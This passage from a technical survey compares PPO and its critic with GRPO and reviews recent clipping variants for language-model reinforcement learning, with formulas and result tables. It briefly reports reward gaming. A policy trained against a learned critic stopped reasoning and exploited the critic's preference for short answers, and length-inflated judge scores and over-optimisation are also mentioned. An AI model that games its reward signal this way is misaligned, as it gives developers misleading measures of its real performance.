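The usual λ of 0.95 worked poorly for long reasoning. In a 1,000-token solution, the last token's δ has a weight of less than 10⁻²² in the first token's advantage. The early tokens therefore learn almost entirely from the critic's value estimates, and an untrained critic can push the policy in the wrong direction.

Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model doesn't solve this, because the reward model was trained to score only complete responses. With verifiable rewards, there is usually no reward model to copy. In *R-Search* (2025), which trained models to answer questions with a search engine, GRPO generally did better than PPO, especially with the larger model and on questions that needed several searches. *R-Search* attributed PPO's weaker results to the critic's instability early in training.

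The simplest fix is to set λ to 1, so that an imperfect critic adds noise but no bias. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that the Open-Reasoner-Zero project trained stably with ordinary PPO at λ = 1, and that the Logic-RL project found PPO with this setting clearly outperformed GRPO.

Two methods from 2025, VC-PPO and VAPO, pretrain the critic on responses from the starting policy, so it can already predict outcomes when policy training begins. They also use decoupled GAE, which gives the critic and the policy different values of λ. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that the critic typically trains with λ = 1, so it learns from the final reward rather than its own later predictions. The policy can still use a lower λ to reduce noise.

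VAPO also adjusts the policy's λ to the length H of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

With α = 0.5, λ is 0.998 for 1,000 tokens and 0.9995 for 4,000. In both cases the observed final reward has a weight of about 0.14 in the first token's advantage. A larger α gives the final reward more weight and the critic's forecasts less.

### Value flattening

A critic that has learned to predict the final reward may still fail to identify which part of a response mattered. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They stopped the model partway through a solution, had it finish many times from that point, and compared its success rate with the critic's forecast.

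The success rate often jumped or fell sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's forecast barely moved or sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The team calls this value flattening. In a simulated maze where they could calculate the true values, the forecasts grew smoother and less accurate as the maze got larger.

One cause they propose is the critic's loss. With λ = 1 and a single final reward R, every token in a response has the same target. If v_t is the forecast at token t and v̄ is the average forecast over T tokens, the loss splits into two parts:

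(1/T) Σ_t (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ_t (v_t − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation in the critic's forecasts within a response. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.4 at one point and 0.8 at a later one, and the response succeeds. A critic that forecasts both correctly has a loss of 0.20, while one that forecasts 0.6 at both points has a loss of 0.16.

Over enough responses, including those that fail after the first point, the correct forecasts still have a lower average loss than flat ones. So the penalty can explain why a critic learns the differences slowly from limited data, but it doesn't make them impossible to learn.

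The other proposed cause is that neighbouring tokens have almost the same preceding text. Their gradients are similar, so training on every token repeats nearly the same update and makes the forecasts for nearby tokens more alike.

The team's remedy, SP³O, trains the critic on only a few widely spaced tokens per response. Using three tokens reduced the critic's prediction error by 36 percent at the 30 percent mark of the response, by 11 percent at the 60 percent mark and by 21 percent at the 90 percent mark. The policies also improved at both model sizes the team tried, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

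Some flatness in a critic's forecasts is correct. Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, found that a model's chance of solving a mathematics problem often settled well before the end of its response. But where the chance does change, a flat critic loses its main benefit over GRPO. At λ = 1, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the forecast, so a constant forecast gives every token the same advantage, as GRPO does.

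### When a critic pays for itself

Comparisons like those in *Logic-RL* and *R-Search* usually use one kind of task and one batch size, meaning the number of episodes, or responses, per policy update. Wei and colleagues varied both in more than 1,200 training runs.

Their explanation starts from the direction of the gradient. A method's alignment c is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true one, so 1 means the same direction. Its noise scale ν is the variance of the gradient from one episode, relative to the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of size B, the expected cosine between the batch's gradient and the true gradient is approximately

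c / √(1 + ν/B)

Larger batches reduce noise, but they can't raise the expected cosine above c. PPO's critic adds bias but reduces noise, so suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. At B = 100, the expected cosines are 0.57 for PPO and 0.45 for GRPO. At B = 1,600, they are 0.78 and 0.89. They are equal at a batch size of about 433.

The team also proved that when the only reward is a bounded score at the end, the variance of the basic policy gradient grows at most linearly with the number of steps. Longer tasks may therefore need larger batches for GRPO to catch up.

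Most of the runs trained small networks on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged cheetah run. The reward came only at the end, to resemble language model training. The team tried three versions of PPO with VAPO's formula for λ. When α in that formula is 0.1, PPO relies heavily on the critic's forecasts. When α is 1.5, the final reward keeps about half its weight even for the first action. The team used the Dr. GRPO form of GRPO because the standard deviation of rewards can vary enormously between groups when rewards aren't simply right or wrong.

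The table shows the batch size from which GRPO stayed ahead of each version of PPO, or from which PPO no longer led.

| Task and number of steps | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 | Ahead from 4 | Ahead from 4 | Ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | Ahead from 256 | Ahead from 1,024 | Ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 | Ahead from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 |
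| Cheetah, 5 | Ahead from 16 | Ahead from 16 | Ahead from 16 |
| Cheetah, 25 | Ahead from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| Cheetah, 200 | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |

Longer and more complex tasks favoured the critic, as the theory suggested, and gradient measurements supported this. From 5 to 200 steps, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 on the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 on the cheetah. On the cheetah, PPO's gradients always had lower alignment than GRPO's and had a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

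The language model experiments covered mathematics problems with answers of up to 4,096 tokens, and tasks in a computer terminal with up to 64 turns. The policies were a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The table gives average test scores in percent.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
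| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO outperformed GRPO at small batch sizes, by up to 2.7 points on mathematics and 5.9 on terminal tasks. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO matched the versions of PPO that relied less on the critic's predictions and outperformed the one that relied on them heavily.

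Whether the critic justified its extra computation depended on the compute budget. In the terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 while using an estimated 91 GPU-hours (hours on one H100 processor) instead of 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the terminal PPO runs shared. With pretraining included, a single run would take about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. At batches of 2,048, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 percent less computation.

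Only 96 of the runs trained language models, and nine of those were for terminal tasks, with one run for each method and batch size. The two language tasks differ in many ways besides length, so comparing them isn't enough to show that longer tasks favour critics. The critics were also given information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer, though in mathematics a critic without it did about as well. Both methods replaced PPO's clip with a rule that ignored tokens whose probability ratio fell outside a wide range, so the study compares two ways of estimating advantages, not the full algorithms of 2017 and 2024.

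### Other results from 2026

Venkatraman and colleagues more directly tested critics that see information hidden from the policy. In one task, a model filled in a Sudoku grid one cell at a time while the critic could see the solved grid. This doesn't bias the update, because the solution doesn't depend on which token the policy chooses next. It makes forecasting much easier, since the critic no longer has to solve the puzzle.

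Critics with extra information earned the highest training reward in all four of the team's experiments, with the biggest gain on Sudoku. An ordinary critic beat the group average on a mixture of reasoning puzzles but did slightly worse than it on predicting what programs would do. In the program-prediction task, the extra information was just the other responses to the same question and their rewards, so the method doesn't always need a known solution. The team ran each method only two or three times, using batches of 64 or 128 responses. Wei and colleagues also found critics useful at those batch sizes.

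The same team proposed TETHER, which mixes the critic's prediction with the average reward of the other responses in the group. It uses the mix that best predicts the final rewards, so a poor critic gets little weight.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, blamed unstable training on repeated updates to the same batch rather than on the critic. When they took 2 to 16 gradient steps per batch, the policy's outputs either lost nearly all their variety or became increasingly random. With one step per batch, PPO trained stably for hundreds of steps.

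They froze their trained critic and used its score as the reward in place of the answer checker. The critic scored a correct response above an incorrect one 96 percent of the time. At first the policy stopped reasoning, because the critic tended to give shorter responses higher scores. After the team corrected for length and converted the score to pass or fail, the policy performed as well as one trained with the answer checker. Training the critic had already required the checker to grade about 560,000 responses, so this method reduces use of the checker only in later training.

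The critic's predictions also improved as it processed more of a response, but slowly. After 256 tokens, they separated hard problems from easy ones, but ranked correct attempts at the same problem above incorrect ones little more often than chance. By 4,096 tokens, they ranked the correct attempt higher 84 percent of the time.

*Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the individual steps of agents in software environments without a critic. The method saves the environment's state at points where the policy's choice of action is uncertain, then runs several continuations from each saved state. Comparing these continuations removes the noise from earlier steps. With the same number of sampled outcomes, the method scored 3.6 to 6.1 percentage points higher than GRPO and RLOO on online shopping, household and programming tasks. It still uses PPO's clipped objective.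 It requires an environment that a program can save and restore, which is possible for a folder of code but not for a live website or a conversation with a person.

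## 2024–2026: Probability ratios and clipping in large-scale training

GRPO dropped PPO's critic but kept its probability ratio and clipping. In RLHF projects that took few gradient steps per batch, clipping rarely had any effect. It has become important again with long training runs for reasoning, and developers have proposed several ways to change it since 2025.

### How rarely the clip acted in RLHF

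Ahmadian and colleagues removed the clip without harm, but it rarely took effect in their set-up. They took two gradient steps on each batch, and only the second could trigger the clip. At a learning rate of one millionth, one step seldom changed a token's probability by the 20 percent needed to trigger it.

With one gradient step per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the clip never acts, and Lambert notes that programs can then leave it out.

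### Why ratios drift in long runs

Reasoning models can write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more per answer. Lambert explains that one long answer can hold up a whole batch while most processors sit idle. Developers therefore generate text on some processors while training on others. The generating processors receive new parameters only at intervals, so some responses come from an outdated policy. Many developers also split each batch into several updates, so the later updates use samples generated before the earlier ones changed the policy.

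The ratios can differ from 1 even when both sets of processors hold identical parameters. Fast text-generation software, such as vLLM, gives slightly different probabilities from training software for the same token because the two use different low-level code, numerical precision and ways of dividing up the work. *Defeating the trainer-generator* examines a case in which vLLM generates text with 16-bit numbers while the training program calculates gradients with 32-bit ones.

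Small differences per token add up over a long response. If the two programs' log-probabilities differ by a random error of about 0.01 per token, the total error over 10,000 tokens is about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The probabilities they assign to the whole response then typically differ by a factor of about 2.7.

Mixture-of-experts models make this worse because they use only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, for each token, and a tiny change can switch which ones they use. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that in a 48-layer, 30-billion-parameter model, each gradient update changed about 10 percent of the experts used for the same response.

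John Schulman has since given similar reasons why PPO became useful again in language models. He points to numerical error, asynchronous training, noise in calculating probabilities and effects on entropy, and says these weren't anticipated in the original paper.

In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether training still needs a limit on updates when learning rates are very low. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so under a stable method it should eventually solve them all. Training collapsed under two methods with no limit as the gap between the two programs' probabilities grew. Under a method that limited the change in probabilities, training stayed stable and the model solved nearly every problem.

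The team stabilised training by blocking updates only when the advantage was negative and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. At most 0.5 percent of updates met this condition, so very few updates caused the collapse. With a threshold of 0.8, training still collapsed. The team suspects that heavily penalising high-probability tokens damages what the model learned earlier.

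This result is consistent with Ahmadian and colleagues' findings, because they trained on short replies with fairly fresh samples, while this test involved long reasoning and a measurable mismatch between the two programs.

### Which old policy to compare with

The mismatch makes "the old policy" ambiguous. The denominator of the ratio can be either the probability the generating program used when it sampled the token or the training program's recalculation of it.

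Decoupled PPO, which Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman described in 2022, uses two ratios. One corrects for the age of the data, and the other, measured from a more recent policy, determines when to clip. *A-3PO* (Li, Wu and Shen) reports that decoupled PPO is more stable than standard PPO or GRPO when training on old data, but it requires calculating every token's probability an extra time at each training step.

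Qi and colleagues found the opposite in their test, where a previously stable method collapsed when they measured the limit from the training program's recalculated probabilities. They recommend using the generating program's probabilities, which also saves about 25 percent of the training computation by removing the recalculation. Their test concerned numerical mismatch more than old data, so both findings may hold. *PPO*, a page in Thinking Machines' developer documentation, also defines the ratio relative to the policy that sampled the text.

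### A fixed band treats tokens unequally

PPO's clip limits the relative change in a token's probability, so the absolute change it allows depends on how likely the token was. At ε = 0.2, the limits are as follows.

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.08, which it can never reach |

With a clip range of 0.2, a good but rare token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002 before the clip removes its gradient. A token with a probability above 0.83 can never reach the upper limit, and one at 0.9 can fall by 0.18 before it reaches the lower limit.

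TRPO, by contrast, limited the change in the whole distribution. One measure of that change is the total variation distance:

D_TV = ½ Σ_a | π_θ(a | s) − π_old(a | s) | = ½ E[ |ρ − 1| ]

where the average is over tokens sampled from the old policy. Qi and colleagues point out that PPO's clip checks |ρ − 1| for a single token, which is a very noisy estimate of this average. If a token goes from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although little probability has moved. If another falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is about 0.81 and PPO doesn't clip it, although 0.19 of the probability has moved elsewhere.

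To see whether this slowed learning, they removed the clip only for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. A 1.7-billion-parameter model then learned mathematics substantially faster. Most of the tokens affected by the ordinary clip had probabilities below about 0.15 and often occurred where the model's next-token predictions were uncertain.

### DAPO raises the upper limit

*DAPO* (2025) gives the clip separate lower and upper limits:

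min( ρ Â , clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Â ), with ε_high > ε_low

According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), the purpose of setting ε_high above ε_low is to let rare tokens gain probability faster, so that the model explores more. Qi and colleagues used 0.2 for ε_low and 0.28 for ε_high. With ε_high at 0.28, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 in one batch, compared with 0.012 if ε_high were 0.2. If it rose by the full amount every time, it would reach 0.5 after 16 batches instead of 22.

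DAPO trained a more accurate model than GRPO did. Besides raising the upper clipping limit, DAPO averages the loss over all tokens, penalises overlong responses, and replaces questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. The improvement therefore doesn't show how much the higher limit contributed.

Qi and colleagues' experiment with rare tokens gives some reason to doubt that the upper limit matters most. Removing both limits worked best. Removing only the upper limit kept the model's output varied but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made learning much faster at first, but then the output lost its variety and performance dropped.

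### GSPO uses one ratio per response

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response:

s_i = ( π_θ(o_i | q) / π_old(o_i | q) )^(1/|o_i|)

Here q is the question and |o_i| is the number of tokens in response o_i, so s_i is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO replaces ρ with s_i in PPO's clipped objective and uses the same advantages as GRPO.

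Suppose the four tokens in a response have probability ratios of 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8. Their product is 1.08, and GSPO's ratio for the whole response, s_i, is the fourth root of that, about 1.02. With a positive advantage and ε = 0.2, the upper limit is 1.2, so GRPO would remove the first token's gradient, while GSPO would keep all four. If s_i exceeded 1.2, GSPO would remove the gradient for the whole response.

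The reward applies to the whole response, so Lambert argues that the ratio should too. Averaging also dampens the erratic token ratios of mixture-of-experts models. Before GSPO, its developers had to record which experts the old policy used and make the new policy use the same ones when calculating the ratios. They report that GSPO trained stably without this step.

However, the average does not exactly correct for old data. For a 1,000-token response, an s_i of 1.02 means the whole response has become about 400 million times as likely.

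*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested whether the correction contributes anything by training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with two versions of GSPO. Both clipped whole responses, but only one also weighted each gradient by s_i. Their learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO's benefit comes from discarding responses whose probability has changed too much since they were sampled, rather than from the weighting.

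### CISPO keeps every token's gradient

The Chinese company MiniMax introduced CISPO in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Tokens that had large ratios after an update were dropping out of training, so the company limited each token's weight instead of removing its gradient. CISPO maximises the average over all tokens of

sg( clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) ) Â log π_θ

where sg, for "stop-gradient", means that the program treats the clipped ratio as a constant. A token with a ratio of 1.5, an advantage of 1 and an upper limit of 1.28 gets no gradient under DAPO's clip. Under CISPO, it gets 1.28 ∇log π.

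*MiniMax-M1* reports that CISPO reduced noise and made training more stable. The model also used DAPO's replacement of uninformative questions and its length penalty.

CISPO never stops an update, however far the policy has moved. In Qi and colleagues' test on the 1,460 problems, training with CISPO collapsed sooner than training with the same method and uncapped weights. They suggest that capping especially reduces the weight of rare tokens, because their ratios vary most. The cap would then bias training much as PPO's clip does.

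### IcePop discards extreme ratios

IcePop, a rule from 2025, ignores any token whose probability ratio ρ falls outside a wide range. The denominator of ρ is the token's probability under the program that generated the text. IcePop's objective is the average of M(ρ) Â, where M(ρ) equals ρ inside the range and 0 outside it.

Wei and colleagues used this rule for both PPO and GRPO, so their results don't show whether it works better than PPO's clip. They allowed probability ratios from 0.5 to 5, so a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise to 0.05 before it dropped out of the update. The limits are still relative to the token's old probability, so a token at 0.9 could fall to 0.45.

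Unlike PPO, IcePop also ignores the sign of the advantage. It discards a token that has become much less likely even if its advantage is positive, which makes sense if such a large change probably comes from a numerical mismatch.

*Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes a method related to IcePop but stricter. It accepts or rejects each response as a whole and gives every token in an accepted response the same weight.

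### Replacing the clip with a penalty

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, removed the clip altogether. Their method, CFPO, maximises

ρ Â − ( |Â| / 2ε ) (ρ − 1)²

The squared term grows as the ratio ρ moves away from 1. CFPO's objective peaks at ρ = 1 + ε when the advantage is positive and at ρ = 1 − ε when it is negative. PPO's objective is flat beyond those points, but CFPO's falls, so its gradient moves the ratio back toward the peak.

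The table shows how strongly several methods push a token's log-probability when its advantage is +1. It uses ε = 0.2 for PPO and CFPO, limits of 0.8 and 1.28 for both DAPO and CISPO, and a range of 0.5 to 5 for IcePop.

| Ratio | PPO | DAPO | CISPO | IcePop | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −0.31 |
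| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.5 | −2.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 | 0 | −144 |

CFPO still restricts rare tokens more than common ones, because its penalty depends on the ratio. The last row also suggests that CFPO would make a huge correction if a rare token's ratio were 6 only because two programs computed different probabilities for it, even though the policy had not changed.

Çağatan and colleagues compared CFPO with GRPO on mathematics, keeping all other training details the same. They used models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and made up to 16 passes over each batch. Reward rose faster with GRPO at first, but training usually became unstable at about 8 passes and collapsed by 16. CFPO stayed stable and reached similar accuracy. Few developers reuse a batch that often, and with one update per batch the two methods are identical.

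They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a reward model. The baseline used RLOO's advantages with PPO's clip.

| Test | Before RLHF | With clipping | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| IFEval | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |

The clipped version won slightly more often on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where another model judges the answers, but much of its AlpacaEval gain came from longer answers. Its IFEval score also fell far more than CFPO's. This is probably partly because CFPO changed the model more slowly, so training the clipped version for less time might have narrowed the gap.

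*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method that replaces the hard cut-off with a smooth reduction in a token's weight as its ratio moves away from 1. The method can reduce the weight faster for negative advantages, because lowering one token's probability raises the probabilities of many irrelevant tokens. This fits with Qi and colleagues' finding that a few negative updates caused the collapse.

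### Limiting the change in probability

Qi and colleagues' own method, DPPO, returns to TRPO's idea of limiting how far the distribution moves. Storing the full distribution for every token would take too much memory, so DPPO usually checks only the sampled token:

D = | π_θ(a | s) − π_old(a | s) |

It blocks an update when D exceeds a threshold δ and the update would push the probability further in the same direction. In the earlier examples, D is about 0.01 for the rare token and 0.19 for the common one. Any threshold between these values would allow the rare token's change and block the common token's, the reverse of what PPO does.

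The 2015 guarantee for TRPO doesn't cover language models trained without discounting, because its penalty becomes infinite at γ = 1. Qi and colleagues derived a version for responses of up to T tokens. The true improvement is at least the surrogate's prediction minus

2 R_max T (T − 1) D_max²

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute size and D_max is the largest total variation distance at any token. For 1,000 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, keeping this penalty below 0.1 would require D_max to stay under about 0.0002. As with TRPO, the proof supports limiting this kind of change, but the guaranteed limit is too strict to use.

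The team then compared DPPO, CISPO, and a version of GRPO that used DAPO's higher limit. All three methods measured their ratios relative to the generating program's probabilities. In five set-ups, the team trained models of 8 and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations.

DPPO learned faster than CISPO and GRPO with the higher limit, and it reached higher final scores. CISPO collapsed in one of the mixture-of-experts set-ups, and GRPO collapsed in another. DPPO also outperformed both methods when they reused the recorded choice of experts and DPPO did not. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens as well as the sampled one made little difference to DPPO's results.

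This comparison is more direct than those in the original DAPO and CISPO results because all the methods were trained under the same conditions. But DPPO's developers ran it and did not include GSPO, IcePop or CFPO.

DPPO also raised the reward faster and further than GRPO on two RLHF tasks with a learned reward model, though some of that gain could be over-optimisation.
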